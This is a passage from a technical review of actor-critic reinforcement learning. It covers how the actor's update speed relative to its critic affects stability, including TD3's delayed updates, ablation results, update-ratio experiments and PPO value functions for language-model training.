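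Chen and Zhao (2022), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Single-Timescale Actor-Critic*, prove convergence at a constant ratio of actor to critic step size under more realistic conditions than Olshevsky and Gharesifard's. Olshevsky and Gharesifard's critic learns from independent samples of the states the current policy visits in the long run. To get one such sample, the agent must run for a long time and discard everything but the last step. Chen and Zhao's agent learns from every step of a single continuous run, and the number of possible states can be infinite. They also derive an explicit threshold that the ratio has to stay below, but it depends on constants that nobody knows for a real task, such as how sharply the correct values change with the policy.

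Both proofs assume a linear critic and a finite set of actions. They also assume that the policy explores enough. In Olshevsky and Gharesifard's version, there has to be a number $\mu > 0$ such that, for every policy $\theta$ and every direction $x$ of length 1 in the space of the critic's weights,

$$x^{\top} A_\theta\, x \;\le\; -\frac{\mu}{2}$$

The matrix $A_\theta$ describes how training on that policy's data changes the critic's weights on average. The condition means that this training shrinks any error in the weights at an average rate of at least $\mu$. In a problem with finitely many states, it holds if every policy takes every action with at least some fixed probability and the critic's features aren't redundant. Weak exploration makes $\mu$ small, and the bound on the number of updates grows as $\mu^{-2}$. If $\mu$ is ten times smaller, the bound allows a hundred times as many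 updates.

*Stackelberg Actor-Critic* (Zheng, Fiez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of what can go wrong without enough exploration. The actor picks a number $\theta$ between −1 and 1 and earns a reward of $-\theta^2/5$, while the critic estimates this reward as $w\theta$ and adjusts $w$ using only the current $\theta$. With ordinary updates, the two circle around the solution at zero before they reach it. The critic learns at a rate proportional to $\theta^2$, so it learns almost nothing when $\theta$ is close to zero, and no fixed ratio of step sizes can keep it learning faster than the actor. Even a fully trained critic has $w = -\theta/5$, which gives the correct reward but only half the true slope. The paper treats the actor and critic as players in a leader-follower game, where the leader takes the follower's response into account. If the actor leads and includes the critic's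 response in its own slope, it heads almost directly for zero. *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (Pfau and Vinyals, 2016) compares actor-critic methods with generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, can't tell from real ones. The generator corresponds to an actor and the discriminator to its critic, in an environment where the actor can't affect the reward.

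### An actor faster than its critic

Bhatnagar and colleagues go further and reverse the condition, so that the critic's step becomes vanishingly small compared with the actor's. They prove that the values still converge to within any chosen distance of the optimal ones, so a lagging critic is not always dangerous.

The reason is that a fast actor with a slow critic no longer imitates policy iteration. It imitates *value iteration*, which repeatedly applies the update

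$$V(s) \;\leftarrow\; \max_a\, \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma V(s')\,\big]$$

to every state. (Bhatnagar and colleagues minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, but the argument is the same.) While the critic's values $V$ are nearly still, the actor has time to find the best action under them. The critic then takes a small step towards the value of that action, which is the maximum in the formula.

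Value iteration works even though taking the maximum selects overrated states. If every value is within 100 points of the optimum and $\gamma = 0.99$, they are all within 99 points after one round of updates and within about 37 after a hundred. The errors shrink even if the critic's values are far from what the current policy earns and the policy has adapted completely to the critic's errors. The critic moves towards the optimal values, which stay the same when the policy changes, whereas in policy iteration it has to estimate the values of the current policy.

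This result depends heavily on the setting. The critic is a table with a separate entry for each state, so correcting one value doesn't change the others. The algorithm must also update each state and each state-action pair in at least a fixed share of steps. If the critic overrates a state and the policy favours it, continued updates bring its value down.

The actor's update provides another safeguard. For each state and action, the actor stores a preference $\theta(s,a)$, and it chooses actions with higher preferences more often. Written for rewards, the update is

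$$\theta(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; \theta(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,\big]$$

where $r$ and $s'$ come from a fresh sample of what happens after action $a$. A preference rises only if the sampled outcomes are better than the critic's value for the state. Unlike in DDPG, there are no learned action values and so no slope to follow. Only the value of the next state, $V(s')$, can mislead the actor.

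Bhatnagar and colleagues compared critics that learn slower and faster than the actor on grid worlds with 400 to 10,000 states, running each for 100 million steps. In five settings with tables, the slow critic's final values were more than twice as accurate as the fast critic's in three and about as accurate in the other two. Average rewards were roughly 86 to 92, and the two versions were within one point of each other in every setting. With a small neural network instead of a table on a 10,000-state grid, the values remained far from optimal for both versions, and the rewards were again similar. Letting the actor learn faster therefore did no harm in these tests, but grid worlds have few actions and no torques to fine-tune.

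*Two-Timescale Critic-Actor for Average Reward MDPs with Function Approximation* (Panda and Bhatnagar, 2024) extends the proof to linear critics and a single run of experience, so the proof doesn't require a table. It still assumes that every policy's data reduce the critic's errors at some minimum rate. For a squared critic error of $\varepsilon$, the algorithm needs about $\varepsilon^{-(2+\delta)}$ steps, where $\delta$ can be arbitrarily small but not zero. At $\delta = 0$, the actor's and critic's step sizes would shrink at the same rate. The best guarantees therefore come from an actor only slightly faster than its critic in this sense, and they offer little support for a much faster one.

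### A critic that rarely changes

*Actor-Critics Can Achieve Optimal Sample Efficiency* (Tan, Fan and Wei, 2025) presents NORA, an algorithm that combines the theoretical advantages of a nearly frozen critic and efficient exploration. Over $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each, NORA updates the actor after every episode but replaces the critic only when the critic fits the collected data clearly worse than the best available alternative. This happens at most about $dH\log T$ times, where $d$ measures the complexity of the problem. With $d = H = 10$ and a million episodes, that is around 1,400 replacements, up to a constant factor.

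Tan and colleagues explain that this would fail if the critic estimated the values of the current policy, because the policy would keep changing between replacements of the critic and leave its estimates out of date. The algorithm would have to replace the critic far more often, and in their analysis the loss compared with the optimal policy could keep growing in proportion to the number of episodes. NORA's critic therefore estimates the optimal values, as in value iteration, which don't change when the policy does.

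With this design, the actor falls behind the critic. Each replacement can abruptly change which actions the critic rates highest, and the actor needs many updates to adapt. NORA resets the policy to random choice after each replacement and uses a higher learning rate for the actor than a simpler algorithm by the same authors that updates the critic frequently. The long gaps between replacements give the actor time to catch up. The total loss over $T$ episodes grows only like $\sqrt{T}$, and finding a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ episodes.

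NORA relies on *optimism* rather than assuming that every policy explores enough. The algorithm keeps all the value functions that fit the data almost as well as the best one, and uses the highest estimate among them for each action. It therefore overestimates by design, and the actor favors actions that the critic may overrate. Trying such an action does no harm if it is good, and otherwise gives the agent data that show the error. Once the critic fits the data poorly enough, the algorithm replaces it.

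The proof also relies on the critic being optimistic, which means that with high probability it never underrates the optimal policy. The policy then falls short of the optimum by at most the amount the critic overrates the policy's own actions, plus a term for the actor's delay in catching up. The agent keeps taking these actions, so it keeps collecting the data needed to correct the overestimates. Without optimism, the critic could underrate the best action, the actor would avoid it, and no new data would correct the mistake.

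Starting with a dataset from earlier behaviour can also prevent this, even without optimism. Tan and colleagues also analyse a version that does so, and the loss still grows only like $\sqrt{T}$ if the dataset covers what the optimal policy would do and is at least about as large as the number of new episodes. The rarely changing critic therefore needs data on the actions that matter, from either old recordings or deliberate exploration.

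The practical evidence is thin, because maintaining NORA's set of plausible value functions generally takes too much computation. On a simplified Tetris task, NORA did slightly worse than an established method without a separate actor. A neural-network version did better than a strong baseline at steering a simulated ant through a maze, but it started from existing data, left out the policy resets, and replaced full optimism with the best of ten sampled actions. These differences make it a weak test of whether a neural-network critic can safely change so rarely.

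### What makes speed dangerous

A fast actor is dangerous when its changes create critic errors that push it further in the same direction, and when the data that would correct those errors arrive too slowly. DDPG's hopper has both problems. Its actor follows the slope of a neural network critic, and correcting the critic's estimate for one torque also changes its estimates for others. Its training batches contain mostly data from earlier versions of the actor. Olshevsky and Gharesifard note that learning from Bellman targets can diverge even for a fixed policy if the data don't come from the states that policy visits in the long run.

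An even faster actor wouldn't make DDPG as safe as tabular value iteration. Tan and colleagues point out that DDPG and TD3 already come close to estimating optimal values, because their actors nearly maximise the critic. But the critic is a neural network, and maximising over its errors brings back the upward bias that Thrun and Schwartz described for Q-learning. The guarantee that errors shrink by a factor of $\gamma$ each round applies to a table in which the algorithm updates every entry. A network fitted to a limited set of recorded steps can add new errors faster than discounting removes the old ones.

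The danger also depends on the task. The actor can learn as fast as the critic, or faster, without harm if the correct values barely change with the policy or if the actor's movement creates little false slope. When a small policy update can change the correct values a lot, as with the hopper's landings, the critic needs more time between updates. The thresholds in the constant-ratio proofs include this dependence explicitly, but none of the proofs covers a neural network critic with a replay buffer, so a safe ratio for DDPG or TD3 has to come from experiments.

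## What did delaying the actor achieve in TD3?

Delayed actor updates became standard after Fujimoto and colleagues built them into TD3 in 2018. TD3 (Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic policy gradient) is DDPG with three changes. One of them is to update the actor once for every two critic updates. In the paper's tests, this delay clearly helped the hopper robot, may have helped a four-legged robot, and made no visible difference to two others. Another change, training two critics and using the lower estimate, mattered far more for three of the four robots.

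### Why the usual fix failed

Fujimoto and colleagues developed TD3 in response to the overestimation they had measured in DDPG on the Hopper and Walker2d tasks. Their test episodes started from states in the replay buffer. The critic had already trained on such states, so unfamiliar states can't fully explain why its estimates were too high.

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger first tried Double DQN, the remedy that van Hasselt, Guez and Silver had used for Atari. In the actor-critic version, the current actor chooses the next action and the target critic scores it. The value estimates stayed about as inflated as DDPG's. Because the actor changed in small steps, the current and target networks were nearly identical, and the target critic overrated the same actions as the current critic. The slow change limited how far the critic lagged behind the actor, but it also prevented the target critic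 from providing an independent estimate. Training two actors and two critics, with each critic scoring the other actor's choices, reduced the overestimation without removing it.

### A fixed policy and a learning policy

The TD3 paper's hopper experiment, described earlier, bears more directly on what happens when a policy learns faster than its critic. It compared a fixed policy with a learning one, using target networks that moved 1%, 10% or 100% of the way toward the original networks at each update. With the fixed policy, the value estimates settled at similar levels at all three speeds. They diverged only when the target networks moved quickly and the policy was still learning.

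The critic learned in the same way in both cases, so training a neural network with its own estimates as targets was not enough to cause the divergence on this task. The divergence also required a policy that learned from the critic.

Unlike a fixed policy, though, a learning policy keeps changing the correct values, so the critic lags. It also moves towards the actions that this particular critic overrates. One could separate the two effects by recording the sequence of policies from one training run and training a fresh critic to evaluate each in turn. The correct values would change just as fast, but the policies couldn't respond to the new critic's errors. Fujimoto and colleagues report no such test, so it is unclear how much of the divergence came from lag alone.

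The experiment varied the speed of the target networks but kept the actor's update schedule the same. Some runs were stable and others diverged, so an actor updating at DDPG's normal pace doesn't necessarily ruin its critic. Fujimoto and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the policy should update less often than the critic, so that the critic's error can shrink before each policy change. This is plausible, but testing it requires comparing the same algorithm with and without the delay.

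### One step of TD3

TD3 starts with two critics that have different random parameters, one actor, a target copy of each, and an empty replay buffer. The hopper acts at random for the first 1,000 time steps. After that, every time step goes as follows:

1. The actor chooses torques for the current state. The algorithm adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, applies the result to the hopper, and stores the step in the buffer.
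2. The algorithm draws a batch of 100 stored steps.
3. For each stored step, the target actor chooses an action for the next state $s'$. The algorithm adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, cut off at ±0.5, which gives the action $\tilde a$.
4. Both target critics score this action, and the lower score goes into the Bellman target:
$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} Q_{\theta'_i}(s', \tilde a)$$
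If the hopper fell on that step, the target is just the reward $r$.
5. Both critics take one training step towards this same target.
6. If the number of the time step is a multiple of $d$, the actor takes one step uphill on the first critic, and all three target networks close 0.5% of the gap to their originals.

Fujimoto and colleagues updated the actor once for every two updates of each critic ($d = 2$). Over a million time steps, each critic makes about a million updates and the actor about half a million.

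### What each change does to a spurious peak

Suppose the first critic has a spurious peak at a hard push-off in some landing position, which it overrates by 10 points. The delay gives the critics one more update before the actor's next move towards the peak. The earlier example with two learning rates gives an idea of what this is worth. If the critic learns $d$ times as fast as the actor and both rates are small, the action strays from the best one by at most

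$$d^{-d/(d-1)}$$

This is 0.25 for $d = 2$, compared with 0.37 when the actor and critics learn equally fast, and the largest loss of true value falls by slightly more than half. For $d = 10$ the action would stray by only 0.08. A delay of two is therefore mild, and it helps only if the critics would eventually correct the peak.

Descriptions of TD3 often overstate what the delay does. It gives the critics one extra update, on a batch of 100 steps, for each policy update, which is far too little for them to converge. Yet *The HydroGym Reinforcement Learning Platform for Fluid Dynamics* (2025), which presents a set of fluid-control tasks, says that the delay lets the critics converge before the policy changes and so prevents the policy from exploiting their temporary errors. OpenAI's tutorial page *Twin Delayed DDPG* makes the more modest claim that the delay damps the volatility that arises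 because each policy update changes the critic's target.

Taking the lower of the two scores in step 4 is called *clipped double Q-learning*. The critics start from different random parameters, so they tend to have spurious peaks in different places. If the second critic overrates the push-off by only 1 point, the target for the action before it is about 1 point too high instead of about 10. The actor still moves toward the first critic's peak, because its update uses only that critic, but much less of the error spreads to earlier states.

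The two critics also share some errors, since they train on the same batches towards the same targets, and taking the minimum can't remove a peak that both have. Their shared errors are also why Fujimoto and colleagues didn't simply use the second critic's score. In some states, the second critic's score is even higher than the first's, which is probably too high already. With the minimum, the target never exceeds the one the first critic alone would give.

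The noise in step 3 is *target policy smoothing*. It makes the target reflect the average score of actions near the target actor's choice, so a narrow peak counts for little. If the critic's error has the shape of a bell curve along one torque, with height $h$ and width $w$ (its standard deviation), noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ reduces its average contribution to

$$h\,\frac{w}{\sqrt{w^2+\sigma^2}}$$

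With TD3's noise (ignoring the cut-off), smoothing reduces a 10-point peak of width 0.05 along one torque to 2.4 points, or to 0.14 if the peak is equally narrow along all three torques. It reduces a 10-point peak of width 0.5 along one torque only to 9.3 points. OpenAI's page accordingly presents smoothing as a defence against an "incorrect sharp peak". Smoothing also averages away real narrow peaks. The critics learn the value of a noisier policy than the one the hopper will finally use, so they underestimate actions that only work when the torques are exactly right.

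### Removing one change at a time

Fujimoto and colleagues then removed each change from the full algorithm and tested the results on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and Ant, a four-legged robot. The table gives the average return over the last 10 evaluations, from 10 training runs of a million steps each. "Retuned DDPG" is DDPG with TD3's network design, learning rates and exploration noise, but none of the three changes.

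| Version | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TD3 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 9,533 | 4,185 |
| TD3 without the delay | 2,407 | 4,696 | 9,591 | 3,754 |
| TD3 without smoothing | 2,393 | 4,034 | 8,988 | 4,155 |
| TD3 without clipped double Q-learning | 1,837 | 2,579 | 9,793 | 850 |
| Retuned DDPG | 1,062 | 2,362 | 8,401 | 564 |
| Retuned DDPG with only the delay | 1,465 | 2,460 | 7,589 | 896 |

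Without the delay, Hopper's return falls 27%, from 3,305 to 2,407, and Ant's falls 10%, while Walker2d and HalfCheetah do about as well or slightly better. If the hopper stays upright for all 1,000 steps, that drop means it moves at about 1.4 metres per second instead of 2.3, though falling early in some episodes would also lower the average. Removing clipped double Q-learning lowers returns much more, by about 44% for Hopper and Walker2d and 80% for Ant. Only HalfCheetah does about as well without it.

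The table has no error bars. Another table in the paper gives standard deviations across the ten TD3 runs, but for the highest average return during training, not the final one. They are about 115 for Hopper, 540 for Walker2d, 860 for HalfCheetah and 1,000 for Ant. If the runs without the delay varied equally, chance alone would typically produce gaps of about 50, 240, 380 and 450 points between two ten-run averages. The actual gaps, in the same order, are 897, 131, 58 and 431. Only the Hopper gap is clearly larger than chance would explain, and it still would be if the runs varied five times as much. The drop on Ant could easily be noise, but adding only the delay to retuned DDPG also raised the average on Hopper and Ant, by 403 and 332 points, which makes a real effect on Ant somewhat more likely.

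It is also unclear why the delay helped the hopper. Step 6 delays the target networks along with the actor, so a target network takes about 280 time steps instead of 140 to close half of a gap. Slower target networks had already stabilised the hopper's estimates in the earlier experiment, with no change to the actor's schedule, so the gain might come partly or entirely from them. Testing a version that updated everything at every step but halved the target networks' rate to 0.25% would help to settle this, but Fujimoto and colleagues don't report one. In Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.td3.td3*, part of a widely used library, a single setting still delays the actor and all the target networks together.

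The delay also halves the actor's total number of updates. The ablation doesn't include a version that halves the actor's learning rate instead, which would have slowed the actor by a similar amount without delaying its updates. The paper also doesn't plot the critic's error with and without the delay, as it does for clipped double Q-learning. The hopper result is therefore consistent with the actor outpacing the critic, but the measurements can't confirm that the delay worked by reducing the critic's lag.

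A detail in the paper's appendix supports the idea a little. The standard DDPG implementation that Fujimoto and colleagues compared against uses a learning rate of 0.0001 for the actor and 0.001 for the critic. Their retuned settings use 0.001 for both and let the target networks move five times as fast. They therefore raised the actor's learning rate tenfold, then used the delay to halve how often it updates. The retuning more than doubled DDPG's return on HalfCheetah, from 3,163 to 8,401, and also helped on Walker2d, but it lowered the return on Hopper from 1,732 to 1,062 and on Ant from 816 to 564. The delay seems to help on these same two tasks, as one would expect if a fast actor or fast target networks caused the trouble there. However, the retuning also changed several other settings, including the batch size and the critic's regularisation.

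The table is fairly good evidence that the actor could skip half of its updates without a noticeable loss on any of the four tasks. On Walker2d and HalfCheetah, updating the actor as often as the critic did no visible harm once the other two changes were in place.

Fujimoto and colleagues chose $d = 2$ as a compromise. They expected a longer delay to reduce the accumulation of errors further, but they trained the critics only once per time step to keep the comparison with other algorithms fair, so a longer delay also meant fewer actor updates. With $d = 10$, the actor would have made only 100,000 updates in a million steps. They judged that too few actor updates would severely impair learning, but they report no results for other values of $d$. Two is still the default in Stable-Baselines3, and *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) uses it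 for an underwater robot that follows pipelines.

### When the lower estimate is too low

Taking the minimum of two critics introduces its own bias. He and Hou (2020) prove in *Reducing Estimation Bias via Weighted Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* that if two estimates are each right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, the lower one is too low by an average of $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about $0.56\,\sigma$.

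Taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates lowers the score of whichever action the target actor picks, so its bias enters every target and accumulates like any other steady error. With $\sigma = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, it would add up to an underestimate of about 56 points if nothing offset it. The earlier argument that underestimates rarely enter a target applies only to actions that the critics happen to underrate.

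In practice the actor's preference for overrated actions does offset some of it. Saglam, Duran and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods*, include this in their calculation. If both critics overrate an action by $\varepsilon$ on average, their errors have the same spread $\sigma$, and the correlation between the errors is $\rho$, the average error of the minimum is

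$$\varepsilon - \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\pi}}$$

For $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\sigma = 3$, the minimum of the two critics' estimates is 0.7 points too low if their errors are independent, but almost 0.5 points too high if the errors have a correlation of 0.9. Clipped double Q-learning can therefore overcorrect or undercorrect, depending on how correlated the critics' errors are.

Both groups compared TD3's estimates with true returns during training. The critics overestimated at first and underestimated later. In Saglam and colleagues' runs, the underestimation on Ant kept growing as the policy improved, while on several other tasks it levelled off. He and Hou also saw small bursts of overestimation later in training on their version of Ant. They suggest that when the agent reaches new states, the critics carry over high values from familiar ones, and further training then lowers the estimates.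 He and Hou don't test this explanation separately, but if it is right, a policy could exploit these temporary errors for a while, even with TD3's safeguards.

Their own remedy sets the target to a weighted average of the two critics' minimum and their mean. With a 45% weight on the minimum, the average return on their simulator's hopper rose from 1,851 to 2,116. This could be chance, since the standard deviations across ten runs were 591 and 283, but the improvement on HalfCheetah was clearer. Saglam and colleagues add a third critic and use the lower of its score and the *higher* of the other two. They report that this improved on TD3 across 12 tasks.

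Low estimates may also affect which data the agent collects. *Exploiting Estimation Bias in Clipped Double Q-Learning* (2024) argues that they can discourage the agent from exploring actions with high rewards. In *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025), Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro saw signs of this in SAC, which also uses the minimum of two critics. When they shrank the actor to as little as 1% of its usual number of weights, the critics' estimates fell and the data it collected became less useful, even for training a full-sized actor. Replacing the minimum with the average or the maximum recovered much of the lost performance. On one hopping task, some small actors then did better than a full-sized actor trained with the minimum.

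*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still takes the standard view that underestimation is usually less dangerous than overestimation, because underestimation may slow improvement, whereas overestimation can drive the actor towards actions that only seem valuable. But taking the minimum of two critics' estimates, as clipped double Q-learning does, is no longer the only practical defence against overestimation. Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, tested 64 versions of SAC on 14 tasks. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the critic's network to a standard range, reduced overestimation more than clipped double Q-learning did. The minimum helped on many walking and running tasks but considerably lowered performance on tasks with a robot arm. It also hurt performance on a hopping task from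 a different benchmark, even in combination with other stabilising methods, so the large benefit Fujimoto and colleagues found on their hopping task doesn't extend to all such tasks.

Work on humanoid robots suggests the same. *FastTD3* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) trained a version of TD3 on many simulated robots in parallel and found that, without layer normalisation, using the minimum of the two critics' estimates generally still worked better than using their average. These comparisons used only three runs per setting. Later that year, *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) added layer normalisation to the critics, and the average then worked better than the minimum.

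## What have later experiments found about update ratios?

Fujimoto and colleagues reported only one delay for TD3, so their results don't show how performance varies with the update ratio. Shah and colleagues varied the ratio in 2026, as part of more than 33,000 training runs on their pump controller. Giving the critic too few updates made results unreliable, while extra actor updates helped one kind of policy and destabilised another. In work on robots and language models, more critic updates helped only if the critic had suitable data and a reasonable starting point.

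### A task without states

In each trial, the agent picks three gains between 0 and 20 for a standard feedback controller. The gains set how strongly the controller reacts to the current error in the water flow, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. The controller then runs a simulated pump for 55 seconds. The reward, roughly between −1 and 0, measures how closely the flow followed its target, with overshoots of more than 5% counting five times as much. Shah and colleagues ran every setting with ten random seeds, for 5,000 trials per run.

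One trial has no effect on the next, so there are no successive states and no Bellman targets. The critic is trained by regression from gains to observed rewards. Its errors can't spread to the values of earlier states, and the correct value of a set of gains stays the same when the policy changes. The actor can still move towards gains that the critic overestimates before enough trials have corrected the critic's estimates. If the relative speed of the two learners still matters in this task, bootstrapping can't be the only reason. But the danger may be greater for a hopper, because its critic also has to track the changing policy.

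### Training the critic until its error is small

Most of their runs use an adaptive schedule for the critic. After each trial, the algorithm draws up to 512 stored trials, measures the mean squared difference between predicted and observed rewards, and updates the critic. It repeats this with new batches until the error falls to 0.001 or the critic has had 100 updates, and then it updates the actor.

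An error of 0.001 means that predictions are typically off by about 0.03, or 3% of the reward range. Random noise in the reward contributes only about 0.0001 to this error, so the critic can reach the threshold. If the noise were ten times larger, it would exceed the threshold by itself, and the critic would usually use all 100 updates allowed. The right threshold therefore depends on both the noise and the scale of the rewards.

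Shah and colleagues compared this adaptive schedule with fixed ratios of 1, 10 and 100 critic updates per trial, using the best learning rate for each. The worst combination was one critic update with ten actor updates, where results varied between runs about 11 times as much as with the adaptive schedule for Gaussian policies, and 5 times as much for beta policies. They describe 10 and 100 critic updates as performing comparably, although most fixed settings had a lower average reward or more variable results than the adaptive schedule. A fixed ratio did better only for beta policies with a single actor update per trial, which performed poorly under either schedule.

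The adaptive schedule never makes more than 100 updates, so it can't train the critic more thoroughly than the largest fixed ratio. It mainly saves updates when the error is already small, and nobody has to find the right number in advance. But it checks the average error on stored trials, which can be low while the critic is badly wrong about the gains the actor will try next. In a task with states, the measured error would be the distance from a Bellman target, which may itself be wrong.

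### More updates for the actor

With the adaptive critic, Shah and colleagues raised the number of actor updates per trial from 1 to 30. Beta policies earned higher rewards and varied less between runs across all three algorithms tested. For Gaussian policies, the average reward hardly changed, but variability rose fourfold with SAC and roughly doubled with the other two.

One of those two was PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which makes an action more likely if its reward was above a baseline, and limits how far each round of updates can change the policy. On this task the baseline is a running average of rewards, so there is no learned critic to exploit, and the doubling in PPO must have another cause. PPO learned from ten trials at a time, and at the highest setting it made 300 updates on each batch, so it may have overfitted to those trials. A similar effect could also explain some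 of SAC's instability.

Beta policies seem to learn less from each actor update than Gaussian ones, which probably explains their gains. With one actor update per trial, they often needed two to three times as many trials as Gaussian policies to converge, and with ten updates this difference mostly disappeared. An update ratio that makes the actor fast with one kind of policy can therefore leave it slow with another.

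Shah and colleagues blamed rapid updates to both the actor and the critic for the collapse described earlier, which occurred when they raised a Gaussian actor's learning rate tenfold while using a fast-learning critic. Their experiment doesn't quite establish this. They never combined the highest actor rates with a slow critic, so the actor's rate alone might have caused the collapse. The actor's learning rate started equal to the critic's, so the tenfold increase took it from 0.03 to 0.3. With the next slower critic, even a thirtyfold increase took it only to 0.1.

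Extra updates were still a safer way to speed up the actor than larger ones, probably because ten small updates recalculate the critic's slope each time, while a single large one follows only the first slope. Good gains lie in a narrow region in this task, and a large step can jump across it.

Making the actor rely less on the critic also helped. One of the algorithms scores each action with a weighted average of its observed reward and the critic's estimate. With the critic's estimate alone, results varied widely between runs. A 30% weight on the observed reward recovered most of the lost performance, and 90% worked best overall. This is harder to do on the hopper, because the observed return there depends on hundreds of later steps and is much noisier than a single reward.

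### Training many times on each new step

Robot-control algorithms such as TD3 and SAC traditionally make one update per environment step. According to *R2R2* (2026), a paper on heavy reuse of experience, this limit was meant to avoid overfitting, and recent methods often make around 20 updates per step instead. These methods use each recorded step far more often, which saves time on a real robot.

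The amount of repetition is easy to work out. If the buffer keeps everything and each of $U$ updates per step draws $B$ recorded steps at random, then by time $T$ the critic has trained on the step recorded at time $i$ about

$$U B \ln\frac{T}{i}$$

times. With TD3's batches of 100 and one update per step, a million-step run uses the thousandth step about 690 times and the 500,000th about 69 times. At 20 updates per step, these figures become roughly 13,800 and 1,400. The early steps come from the worst policies, and the critic sees them most. Shah and colleagues mention a known consequence, "primacy bias", in which an agent overfits its first experiences and then learns poorly from later ones.

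Raising the ratio of critic updates to data can also make the critic diverge, even though the extra updates are meant to make its estimates more accurate. This happened in Hussing and colleagues' experiment with SAC, partly because the actor picked actions that were absent from the data.

Layer normalisation limits this damage, because an unfamiliar action can't produce an arbitrarily high estimate unless the weights after the normalised layer grow. *Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) explains that this makes estimates for unfamiliar actions unlikely to rise far above the values seen in the data. *R2R2* lists other remedies that researchers have combined with high update ratios, including several critics, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and extra data from a learned dynamics model.

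Restricting the critic can also help. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) freezes the critic's random initial weights and trains only a small correction to each weight matrix. For a 512 by 512 matrix, a rank-16 correction has about 16,000 adjustable numbers instead of 262,000. This restriction lowered the critic's loss and improved the policies of SAC and FastTD3. On the pump task, however, larger critics gave more consistent results. These findings are compatible because the pump's critic learns from real rewards, while a critic that learns from Bellman targets can use extra capacity to fit its own mistakes.

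A critic can keep up without heavy reuse of data, however. *Deep Policy Gradient Methods Without Batch Updates, Target Networks, or Replay Buffers* (Vasan, Elsayed and colleagues, 2024) introduced an algorithm that updates the actor and critic once on each new step, then discards the step. SAC, TD3 and PPO all failed on simulated robots when their buffers held a single step. The new algorithm, whose actor follows the critic's slope as SAC's does, often matched the final performance those methods reach with their usual buffers. It relied on normalising the inputs and the network's last hidden layer, and on rescaling the critic's errors. Its critic always trains on the action the current policy has just taken, so it has no old data to overfit.

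### A baseline that lags behind a language model

PPO is also widely used to train language models, where the critic has a different role. The policy is the language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is the next token (a word or part of one). In mathematics and programming, a single reward $G$ usually arrives at the end, when a program checks the answer. The critic, or *value function*, $V(s)$ predicts this reward from the text so far. In the simplest version, training makes each token more or less likely according to its *advantage*

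$$A_t = G - V(s_t)$$

A correct answer therefore counts for more on a hard question than on an easy one.

Unlike the hopper's critic, whose slope the actor follows, the value function in this formula is only a baseline. It doesn't depend on which token the model picks next, so an error in it shifts the advantage of every possible token equally. Averaged over the model's choices, the baseline's effect on the update is

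$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,V(s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s) \;=\; V(s)\,\nabla\sum_a \pi(a\mid s) \;=\; 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. A lagging baseline makes learning noisier, but on average it doesn't pull the policy towards a spurious peak. (PPO's limits on policy changes make this only approximately true.)

Noise alone can still ruin training. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, judge a value function by its *explained variance*

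$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(G - V)}{\operatorname{Var}(G)}$$

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a constant baseline. Below 0, the value function adds noise. They took a fully trained value function for a small grid game, where values averaged about 0.5 in size, and added random noise to its outputs. The policy did worse as the noise increased, and training collapsed completely when the noise had a standard deviation of 10. The policy had no way to exploit random noise in a baseline, so the extra variance must have caused the collapse. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, switching to the average reward whenever explained variance was zero or negative raised the success rate from 31% with ordinary PPO to 60%.

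Many versions of PPO give the value function more influence. They replace part of the final reward with its estimates for later positions in the text, in a proportion set by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. If the value function is wrong by $e(s)$ in state $s$, its errors change the advantage by

$$-\,e(s_t) \;+\; (1-\lambda)\sum_{l\ge 1}\lambda^{\,l-1}\,e(s_{t+l})$$

The first term is the harmless baseline error, but the sum can do harm because the chosen token affects which text follows, so training can favour tokens that lead to overrated text. At $\lambda = 1$ the sum vanishes. At $\lambda = 0.95$, nearly two-thirds of its weight falls on the next 20 tokens, and the final reward has almost no direct effect on tokens thousands of positions earlier.

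In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, using a learning rate for the value function that was twice the policy's. This wasn't enough to make up for the value function's poor initialization. They had initialized it, as is common, from a reward model, which had learned to score only finished answers and gave unfinished ones low scores. The value estimates were too low early in a response and rose as it went on, so early tokens received advantages that were too high. The model's answers became much shorter, and its scores fell.

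Training the value function on a fixed policy's responses before the policy started learning stopped the collapse. Accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 5.6% with ordinary PPO to 29.4% with this pretraining, and to 41.9% when the value function and policy also used different values of $\lambda$. A run in which the policy used $\lambda = 1$ also scored 29.4%, so some of the improvement from 5.6% may come from keeping the value function's later estimates out of the policy's update. Yuan and colleagues' argument that an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the policy's update holds only for the subtracted baseline. Using $\lambda = 0.99$ beat $\lambda = 1$ by 12.5 points, so a little bias was apparently worth accepting.

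They also found that 100 pretraining steps led to higher AIME accuracy than 150 (30.1% against 25.1%), and suspected overfitting. The evidence for this is weak, because scores on two other benchmarks barely changed.

### Faster value functions in 2026

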